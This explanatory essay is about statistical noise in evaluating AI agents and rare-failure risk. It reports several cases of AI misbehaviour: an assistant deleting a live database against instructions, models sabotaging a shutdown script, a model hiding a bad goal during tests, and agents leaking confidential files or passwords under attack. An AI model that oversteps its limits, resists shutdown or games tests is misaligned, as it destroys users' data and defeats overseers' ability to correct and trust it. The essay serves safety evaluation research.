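Lowering the temperature to get steadier results can also change how well an agent performs. In nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. In R2E-Gym, it solved 34.4% and 19.2%. A company that tested it at temperature 0 and deployed it at temperature 1 would have greatly underestimated its success rate. Devstral-2's results hardly changed, but its temperature was only lowered from 0.2 to 0. The KTH researchers conclude that random exploration helps DeepSWE-preview solve problems. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't rule out other explanations, such as greedy decoding trapping the model in a loop.

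Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, and gives an example. A model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. At temperature 1, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the variance between runs is 1/6, which adds up to 1/4. At temperature 0, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets half of the questions right every time and the other half wrong every time. This removes the variance between runs but raises the variance between questions to 1/4, so the total is unchanged. An evaluator who stays at temperature 1 can average away the 1/6 by repeating the questions, whereas at temperature 0 the only way to reduce the noise is to add more questions.

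Changing the temperature can also shift the average score. If the model's chance of answering correctly at temperature 1 varies evenly across questions from 33% to 100%, it gets 67% right at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature 0.

Wang found a similar tradeoff in real data from CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise came from differences between runs at temperature 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2, but the total was similar. An evaluator should therefore use the temperature the agent will use in practice, and reduce the noise by repeating runs.

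### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether one agent is better than another on a fixed benchmark. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* gives a standard formula for how often each agent has to go through the whole benchmark:

n = 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between repeats and Δ is the smallest difference the evaluator wants to detect. The value z₁ = 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of wrongly finding a difference between equally good agents. The value z₂ = 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a true difference of size Δ.

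With a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a difference of 2 points, each agent needs about nine repeats, since 2 × (2.8 × 1.5 / 2)² is 8.8. On SWE-Bench-Verified, that is 9,000 runs for the two agents. A difference of 1 point would take 36 repeats each, because halving the difference quadruples the number. With only one repeat each, the weaker agent would still score higher about 17% of the time if the true gap were 2 points.

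The calculation assumes that the repeats are independent, that their scores follow a normal distribution, and that both agents have the same, known standard deviation. The researchers tested for normality and 11 of the 12 configurations passed, though with ten repeats the test would detect only large departures. Assuming a known standard deviation is a bigger problem, because an estimate of 1.5 points from ten repeats is compatible with a true value from about 1.0 to 2.7, which would require between 5 and 30 repeats. The formula also treats the 500 tasks as fixed, so it does not show whether the better agent would still score higher on other tasks.

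For that wider claim, Miller and Wang recommend paired comparison, which subtracts the two agents' scores task by task. If both agents find the same tasks hard, much of the variation between tasks cancels out. Wang illustrates the gain with HumanEval, a coding test of 164 questions. Without pairing, two models that score about 50% must differ by about 11 points before the difference is significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

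### Intraclass correlation

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, suggest publishing another number beside accuracy. The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, comes from psychology and medicine, where researchers use it to check whether repeated measurements agree:

ICC = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance between runs)

An ICC of 1 means every run of a task gives the same result, while an ICC near 0 means knowing the task hardly helps to predict the result.

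They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of 165 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants with three levels of difficulty. They did the same with 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. The variance between runs in the last column follows from their other figures:

| Test | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
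| GAIA level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| GAIA level 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| GAIA level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| GAIA level 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| GAIA level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| GAIA level 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 0.09 |

GPT-5's results on a given level 3 question varied about twice as much as GPT-4o's, even though its ICC was twice as high. Mustahsan and colleagues read the higher ICC as a gain in consistency. But GPT-4o failed almost every question at that level, so its success rate differed little between questions, which lowers the ICC however consistent the model is. The ICC is most useful for comparing agents with similar accuracy on the same tasks. If two agents both score 73%, one with an ICC of 0.66 and the other with 0.30, the agent with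 the lower ICC is more erratic.

Estimating the ICC takes many runs. For GPT-4o on level 3, the estimate was 0.43 after two runs per question and 0.30 after 64. Estimates settled after about 8 to 16 runs per question on the two easier levels and about 32 on the hardest.

With a fixed number of runs, an evaluator can estimate average accuracy more precisely by adding tasks than by repeating them. If the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs, 400 runs spread over 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 400 runs spread over ten. Measuring an agent's reliability on one task still requires repeating that task.

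### Fifty-two attempts at the same job

A company choosing a coding agent may care more about one job of its own than about a benchmark. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied this situation with 584 runs on a single task. The agent receives working code that trains a program to predict which US flights will leave at least 15 minutes late, and has 40 experiments to improve the code. The researchers then score the result on a million flights the agent has never seen. The score is the chance that the program gives a late flight a higher risk of delay than a punctual one. Guessing scores 0.5, and the original code scores 0.7148.

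The main part of the study tested six pairings of three scaffolds (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two open-weight models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash), running each pairing 52 times. Scores within a pairing had a typical standard deviation of 0.0107, while the average scores of the six pairings differed by at most 0.0095. Retraining the same finished code changed its score by only about 0.0002, so almost all of the variation came from differences in the code the agents wrote.

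Three runs per scaffold were too few to rank the scaffolds reliably. When the researchers compared two scaffolds on the same model with that many runs, the one with the lower long-run average scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. Telling a model's best scaffold from its worst would take about 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model, by the usual sample-size formula.

Larger differences were easier to see. All 302 runs that followed the task's rules beat the original code. In a further 156 runs, the researchers replaced GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3, which raised the average by 0.0091, about seven standard errors. But a team that tried each model once would still have had a 28% chance of seeing the smaller one do better.

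Ten of the 312 runs in the main part broke the rules, for example by training on data meant only for evaluation. These included the seven highest-scoring runs. Leaving out all ten barely changed the spread between the pairings' averages, but it lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695. A team that kept its best-scoring run would therefore probably have picked one that broke the rules. After such runs were rejected, keeping the best of three attempts gave a median score 0.0081 higher than a single attempt. Three attempts were still far too few to show which scaffold was best.

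These flights were all from 2006, as was the data the agents had used to check their work. When the researchers tested the finished programs on a million flights from 2007, only a third of the average improvement remained, and 33 of the 446 programs that followed the rules did worse than the original code. Scoring more runs on the 2006 flights would not have revealed this.

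## Erratic failures and consistent failures

In 2025, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database against its instructions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites the case as an example of an agent that seemed capable in tests but failed in use. One such incident is not enough to tell whether the agent would do the same in most runs or only rarely. If the agent usually deletes the database, its operator can reproduce the fault and check whether a fix has worked. If it does so once in 10,000 runs, the operator may never see it happen in testing and has to rely on precautions such as backups and limited permissions.

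### What one bad action shows

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 5% chance that an agent has a settled tendency to take a bad action. An agent with the tendency takes the action in 80% of runs, and one without it does so in 2%. The overseer sees the bad action in one run. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior chance of each possibility by the chance of seeing the bad action if that possibility is true. This gives 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 for the tendency and 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 for an unlucky draw, so the chance of a settled tendency is now 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.019), or 68%. If the agent takes the action again in a second run, the chance rises to 99%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 30%.

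The calculation assumes the overseer chose the run without knowing how it would end. Someone who finds one bad action after searching 100 runs has overwhelming evidence against the 80% rate, since the other 99 runs were clean. Incidents that reach the news have usually been selected this way, and outsiders rarely know how many uneventful runs there were.

Repeating a run shows how often an agent does something, but not why. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues told reasoning models to allow themselves to be shut down while working through a series of problems. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later found that most of the resistance disappeared when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over finishing the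 task. The models had apparently been interpreting an ambiguous instruction differently from run to run.

Graham and colleagues also tested how often models contradict themselves. A model with stable views can still give varying answers if a question is ambiguous or if it has no preference, so they wrote 175 short, clear questions that were either high-stakes or had an obviously desirable answer. Each model answered every question 20 times. Claude Opus 4.8 then grouped the answers into positions, separating two answers if no agent could sincerely hold both. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, averaged the equivalent of 1.06 equally common positions per question, where 1 would mean taking the same position every time.

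A version of GPT-4.1 with extra training on insecure code, which researchers use to study misalignment, averaged about 2.4. It gave five incompatible identities when asked 20 times who it was, while the original GPT-4.1 gave one. When asked about its goals, it answered once that it wanted maximum power and another time that it wanted a better world. The answer about power is therefore poor evidence that the model consistently pursues power. The extra training also cut its score on a maths test from 94% to 78%, so general damage may explain some of the contradictions.

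### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is consistent from run to run. They used a standard decomposition from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between a model's average result and the correct one, and variance is the spread of its results between runs. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, after adding up each quantity over all tasks:

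error-incoherence = total variance / total error

For a pass-or-fail task, a pass counts as 1, a failure as 0, and the correct result is 1. If an agent passes with probability p, its average squared error is 1 − p, which is the sum of its squared bias, (1 − p)², and its variance, p(1 − p).

Suppose two agents each have an average score of 50% on the same two tasks. The first passes the easy task 90% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time. Its errors are 0.1 and 0.9, which add up to 1. Its variance is 0.09 on each task, or 0.18 in total, so its error-incoherence (total variance divided by total error) is 18%. The second agent passes both tasks 50% of the time. Its errors also add up to 1, but its variance is 0.25 on each task, or 0.5 in total, so its error-incoherence is 50%.

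For pass-or-fail tasks, error-incoherence is the chance that a new run passes if an overseer picks one of an agent's failures at random and runs that task again. Nine in ten of the first agent's failures are on the hard task, where a new run passes 10% of the time, and the rest are on the easy task, where it passes 90% of the time. The agent's error-incoherence is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. Error-incoherence does not measure how often the agent fails.

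### Longer runs and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025. They sampled at least 30 answers to each question in GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and to each of a set of safety questions, such as whether a model would accept being disconnected. They also ran each model on SWE-Bench-Verified 30 times and recorded which software tests each repair passed. The 30 GPQA samples used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three samples for each set, so their variance reflects changes in the prompt as well as sampling randomness.

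In all the models, errors were more incoherent on questions that took more reasoning and on coding tasks that took more actions. On one safety question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers in almost every sample, though Hägele and colleagues chose this example because its variance was among the highest.

On the GPQA questions, bias and variance both rose with longer reasoning, but variance rose faster. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so a commenter on the website LessWrong called the result trivial, arguing that harder tasks cause more mistakes while nothing makes a wrong goal more common. But because bias rose too, variance was not certain to rise faster.

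To separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split each question's samples at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but errors were much more incoherent in the half with longer reasoning. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a LessWrong post, suggests this could be because a short chain of reasoning may justify only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can justify more. The effect could then come from the questions, regardless of the model. The experiment doesn't rule this out, so it shows that long reasoning accompanies inconsistent errors, but not that it causes them.

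A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers had a stronger effect. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, while bias stayed the same. For example, if squared bias is 0.04 and variance is 0.16, error-incoherence is 80%. Averaging four answers cuts variance to 0.04 and error-incoherence to 50%. Averaging is rarely practical for an agent that acts in the world, because actions such as payments and deletions can't be undone and averaged with other attempts.

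Model size had mixed effects. On easy questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose as the models grew, although the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. These small models always chose the most likely token, so the variance came from different starting points, not from sampling.

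### The effect of accuracy

On a single pass-or-fail task, error-incoherence is p(1 − p) / (1 − p), which is just p, the pass rate. An agent that improves equally on every task therefore becomes more "incoherent" by this measure even as its results become steadier. The outcome consistency score from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the average of (2p − 1)², does not have this problem:

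| Pass rates on two tasks | Error-incoherence | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 18% | 0.64 |
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 90% and 90% | 90% | 0.64 |
| 99% and 99% | 99% | 0.96 |

Graham and colleagues found a similar problem in the formula that Hägele and colleagues mainly used for multiple-choice questions, which uses logarithms of probabilities instead of squared error. When each sample is a single letter, the result is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number of wrong answers. If the most common answer is correct, the two numbers are equal, so the ratio is 1. A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine scores 1.000, the maximum. One that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine varies its answer just as often but scores 0.125. A model that spreads its nine answers evenly over three options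 scores 0.940, so it counts as more coherent than the model that is nearly always right.

Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the original data on the hardest fifth of MMLU using four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question differ. On all four, the largest model was more consistent than the smallest in each of three families (Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3), although error-incoherence had risen with size in Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The larger models gave conflicting answers less often, but a larger share of their remaining errors were on questions they usually answered correctly.

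This is a serious objection to the finding about model size, but it does not explain the finding about length. Accuracy generally fell on questions with longer reasoning, which would tend to lower error-incoherence, but error-incoherence rose.

### Industrial accidents and wrong goals

Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI systems' failures at complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown. They reason that errors become less consistent as tasks get longer, that larger models do not reliably reverse this, and that future systems will take on longer tasks.

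RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that consistent errors in these experiments come from a lack of ability. A model that always gets the same chemistry question wrong probably has a misconception, which counts as bias but has nothing to do with pursuing a bad outcome. Hägele and colleagues themselves say that the training objectives in their tasks had no meaningful flaws. Where the training objective is wrong, they expect bias to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model will pursue that objective more accurately. They therefore recommend more research on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what its developers intended.

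RobertM also points out that a high share of variance doesn't measure how much harm a model does, and that a model could hide a bad goal during tests. In the discussion of the post, one of the paper's authors replied that such a model would show up as bias, since it would consistently cause an outcome that nobody intended. This is true only if the tests include situations in which the model acts on the goal, because the goal adds nothing to bias or variance while the model behaves well.

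A commenter defended the inference on other grounds, arguing that a capable system with a wrong goal would usually know the best way to achieve it and have little reason to randomise, so inconsistent failures are some evidence against such a goal. Another commenter answered that randomising is often the best strategy. A rock-paper-scissors player who wants to avoid being exploited should choose randomly among the three moves with equal probability, so their moves vary even though their goal stays the same.

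Whether a steady goal looks erratic also depends on what the overseer records. Suppose an agent wants to get confidential files out of a company, and emails them in one run, uploads them in another and hides them in a public document in a third. An overseer who records actions sees three different failures, but one who records outcomes sees the same leak every time. An agent that deliberately leaks files in one run out of ten is harder to recognise, even from outcomes. It passes 90% of the time, so its error-incoherence is 90%, the same as if the leaks were accidents.

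The authors accepted part of the criticism. One suggested that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for the measure, and another apologised for sloppy writing in the blog post. The revised post calls the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures and says the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence is inconsistent. But they still expect measured trends to predict the errors of much more capable systems better than thought experiments do. The commenter who defended the inference considered the results "extremely weak evidence" that such systems will be more prone to confusion than to scheming. That assessment seems about right, because the tests gave the models few opportunities to pursue a goal of their own.

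Rerunning the agent with small changes can help find the cause of a particular failure. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, suggests repeating the important instruction just before the agent decides. If the agent then behaves well, it had probably lost track of the instruction over a long run. If it behaves well only when given an explicit chance to ask for more information, it had probably failed to check something. Failures that persist after both changes are more likely to reflect bad values. The post predicts few such failures but does not test this.

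### Consistency and predictability

An overseer can tolerate some erratic failures if they can tell which runs have gone wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* therefore measures consistency between identical runs separately from predictability, which it scores by how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success.

Consistency covers an agent's path and use of resources as well as its outcomes. Suppose an agent searches, reads, edits and tests in one run, and reads, searches, edits and tests in another. It gets full marks for using the same actions in the same proportions, but only 0.5 for order, because turning one sequence into the other takes two changes out of four steps. Token and compute use varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA.

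The two main parts of predictability are calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident about its successes than its failures. An agent that passes 70% of its tasks and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but an overseer can't use its confidence to choose which results to check. This agent scores 0.79 on a combined measure, one minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. An agent with the same pass rate that states 95% confidence in its successes and 30% in its failures scores 0.97.

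The researchers used 165 GAIA tasks and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 that contained errors. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. Across two years of releases, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy.

Two agents with the same accuracy can therefore need very different oversight. An operator can give people the kinds of task that one agent always fails, but has to check every result from an agent that fails on different tasks each time, unless its confidence shows which results are doubtful. In these tests, the agents rated their confidence only after finishing a task. Those ratings may help an overseer decide whether to accept a report, but they come too late to stop an agent from damaging a database.

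## What a clean sample says about rare behaviour

A clean sample is a set of test runs in which an agent never does the thing an overseer is worried about. When an agent draws its actions at random, one clean run shows only that the bad action is not certain. An agent that leaks a password in one run out of five passes a single test 80% of the time and ten in a row 11% of the time. An agent that leaks it in one run out of 10,000 passes 1,000 tests in a row 90% of the time, but would leak it about 1,000 times in ten million runs.

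### Refusals that change from run to run

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, first released in December 2025, measured how often this matters when a model has to refuse a harmful request. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four small open-weight models, running each request at four temperatures with five seeds per temperature. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

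A prompt "flips" if its answers do not all get the same label. Across the five seeds, an average of 7.8% of prompts flipped at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

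The flips at temperature 0 come partly from numerical nondeterminism. Qwen 2.5 wrote the same text all five times for only 17.6% of prompts. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 came instead from the judge, which gave different labels to identical texts.

Many flips were between refusal and partial compliance. Across 20 answers to each prompt, 24.9% of prompts flipped, but only 11.4% did when partial compliance counted as refusal. Unclear rules seem to cause much of the instability. Among 112 requests for copyrighted material, 89% had fewer than 16 of 20 answers in agreement, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

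Larsen estimates that a single try misclassifies 7.6% of prompts for Llama 3.1 8B alone, with all four temperatures combined. The error was 1.3% at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1.0. A try misclassifies a prompt when its label differs from the most common label for that prompt. This standard is lenient for safety, because an attacker needs only one compliance. If a model complies in 3 answers out of 20, the most common label is still "refusal", so a test that samples one refusal counts as correct. For prompts that produced at least one full compliance in 20 answers, Larsen calculated that the median attacker would need two tries.

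Twenty answers will usually miss a behaviour that occurs in one answer in 1,000. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 answers at temperature 1 to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests at temperature 0, but gave at least one to 74.0% of them over the 10,000 samples. For Phi-4, another small model, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. The exact figures depend heavily on the judge, because one that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag about 63% of requests at least once.

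### What temperature 0 hides

Suppose an agent's first token decides whether it obeys a harmful request, with an 80% chance of refusal and a 20% chance of compliance. At temperature 0 it always picks the more likely token, so it would refuse every time in 1,000 tests. At temperature 1 it would comply in about 200 of them. *Stochastic CHAOS* calls the apparent safety at temperature 0 an "illusion of robustness".

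Greedy decoding can even hide what an agent usually does, because choosing the most likely token at each step may not produce the most likely behaviour. If one opening token has a 30% chance and leads to refusal, while seven others have a 10% chance each and lead to compliance, the agent complies 70% of the time at temperature 1 and never at temperature 0. Greedy decoding can also overstate how often the agent complies. If a single token with a 60% chance leads to compliance, the agent complies every time at temperature 0.

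Differences between non-zero temperatures matter too. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, sampled answers to one prompt and found no harmful ones at temperature 0.7 but four at 1.0. In Larsen's tests, however, full compliance was least common at temperature 1.0, perhaps because the answers were less coherent. Because a higher temperature can raise or lower the risk, evaluators who tested at the wrong one can't simply correct their results afterwards.

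### The rule of three

Statisticians have a simple way to work out what a clean sample rules out. Suppose an agent fails with probability p in each run, independently of the other runs. The chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

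p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. Medical researchers have discussed it since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and use it for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. The table gives the exact bounds for an agent, and the number of failures that ten million uses would contain at that rate:

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in ten million uses |
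|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2.6 million |
| 100 | 3.0% | 295,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |

A thousand clean runs are therefore consistent with up to 30,000 failures. This is an upper limit, not a best guess, and the true rate may be zero. The same runs are strong evidence against a failure rate of 1%, because at that rate only about one in 23,000 samples of this size would be clean.

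*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) uses this arithmetic to argue against letting an agent act unattended after ten successes. An agent with a 25% failure rate would pass ten trials in a row about 6% of the time. Lowering the bound to 0.5% takes 598 clean runs. Even then, an agent that failed at that rate would average five failures in 1,000 unattended actions, with a 99.3% chance of at least one.

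### How the premises fail

The rule assumes that the runs are independent draws. Suppose the thousand runs cover ten prompts with 100 runs each, and the agent either always or never fails on a given prompt. The evaluator has made only ten independent tries, so the bound is 26% of prompts instead of 0.3%. Actions within one run are also correlated, since an agent that has misread its instructions may repeat the same mistake at every step. *Scan the Skill* therefore treats the number of trials from the formula as a minimum.

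The rule also assumes that the test runs are a random sample of the situations the agent will meet in use, with the same model, tools and settings. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind the test omits, and the agent fails on 20% of them. Its overall failure rate is 0.2%, or 20,000 failures in ten million uses, but no number of clean runs on the other 99% would reveal it. Attackers look for such gaps, and ordinary users find new uses for an agent after its release. A model that recognised a test and could choose its own rate of misbehaviour would also break this assumption.

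Human review can make a clean record misleading. *Scan the Skill* describes a system in which a person approves each action and any rejection resets the count of successes to zero. A clean streak therefore contains only actions the reviewer approved, so it may reflect the reviewer's standards more than the agent's behaviour.

A third assumption is that the evaluator notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If an evaluator's judge catches only half of an agent's failures, a thousand runs with no detected failures are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.6%.

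An evaluator must also know what to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses the number of failure types seen exactly once in testing to put an upper bound on the chance that a new session will show a type not seen before. If 3,000 test sessions contain 30 types seen only once, a simple estimate of that chance is 30/3,000, or 1%. The paper's bound adds a margin for random variation and stays valid even if the evaluator checks it after every session, but the test sessions must resemble those in real use.

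### When a few prompts carry most of the risk

Multiplying an agent's average failure rate by its number of uses gives the expected number of failures, but does not show which prompts will cause them. Suppose one agent fails 0.05% of the time on every prompt. Another fails half the time on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest, which gives the same average. An evaluator picks 100 of the 1,000 prompts at random and runs each ten times. The first agent fails at least once in 39% of such tests, but the second does so in only 10%, because the test usually leaves out the bad prompt. Anyone who finds that prompt can make the second agent fail by running it a few times.

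Real models can be this uneven across wordings of the same question. Angell and colleagues used Grok-3 to reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. By their estimate, Llama-3.1-8B had about a one in eight million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. With the worst of the 25 rewordings, the chance was 28%. Asking the original question a thousand times would almost certainly have given a clean sample.

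### Forecasting the riskiest query

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for using a small test to forecast how risky the worst queries will be in a much larger deployment. The method, developed mainly at Anthropic, can work even if no test query has produced a failure.

Jones and colleagues began by giving each test query an elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the behaviour. If 3 of 1,000 answers do, the probability is about 0.3%. Unlike a single pass or fail, this shows how close a query comes to causing a failure. Sampling so many answers takes a lot of computation, so in most experiments they instead calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence from the model's token probabilities.

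The next step is to look only at the riskiest queries. In a set of 1,000, the highest elicitation probability is typically near the level that one query in 1,000 exceeds. A set of 100,000 will usually contain a riskier one. To forecast how much riskier, the method converts each probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and minima, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If S is the share of queries above a given score, ln S falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit a line, ln S = a × score + b, to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one query in n should exceed:

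score for one query in n = −(ln n + b) / a

For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−3. The exponent has halved, and on this line it halves again each time n grows tenfold. One query in 10,000 should then have a probability of at least 10^−1.5, or about 3%, and one in 100,000 at least 10^−0.75, or about 18%. A developer whose worst query in a test of 1,000 had a probability of about 0.1% would therefore expect the worst of 100,000 queries to have a probability of about 18%.

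From the extended line, Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability, the share of queries above a chosen threshold, and the aggregate risk. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every query once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure over many queries can be high even if each query is fairly safe. If each of a million queries independently has a one in a million chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

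They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and the corresponding base models. The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 queries and covered deployments up to three orders of magnitude larger. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, served as a comparison. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten:

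| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. A minority of very poor forecasts must account for much of it, since 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Forecasts from the line were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. In a smaller experiment that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error for the highest probability was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

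The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own weights elsewhere. It was used to forecast the highest probability of a bad choice across 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points when no prompt in the test had reached 50%.

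A forecast based on only ten scores can change depending on which queries happen to be in the test set. Jones and colleagues also drew test and deployment queries from the same distribution. They expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but did not test this.

### Where the forecast breaks

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the forecast to toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The behaviour they forecast was starting an answer with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tested.

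They show that this can happen even when test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. In one experiment, the model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts contains no such attack 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 prompts contains about three on average. When the test set contains no attacks, its ten highest scores describe only the ordinary prompts, so a line fitted to them gives no information about the attacks, and neither would a better formula.

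Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, then trained the model to reduce the error when forecasting from the test set to the deployment set. On new passwords, the squared error fell by a factor of about 60, and the highest chance of a leak also fell sharply. The method needs many training prompts, including rare kinds, and they have tried it only on models of up to eight billion parameters. Training against a risk score can also teach a model to score well without becoming safer, such as by leaking the password later in its answer. They checked for this in 8,064 longer samples per model and found no leaks after training, compared with 388 before.

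*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) measures the tail of a distribution directly by breaking a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those produces a very long answer, and one in ten of those produces an enormous one, the chance of an enormous answer is one in 1,000. The method generates new prompts near the most extreme ones so far, and can produce an estimate with as few as 200 evaluations. It needs no access to a model's internals, so it also works on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But its artificial prompts are unlike real requests, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in actual use, a problem that forecasts built on real conversations avoid.

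### Finding rare answers without waiting for them

An evaluator who can read a model's token probabilities can find rare answers without waiting for them to turn up in random samples. If a token with a 1% chance leads to another with a 0.1% chance, and the text is already harmful at that point, the model has at least a 0.001% chance of giving a harmful answer. Nazeri and colleagues search the tree of possible answers for such branches and add up their probabilities. The total is a guaranteed lower bound on the chance of a harmful answer, since any branches they miss could only raise it.

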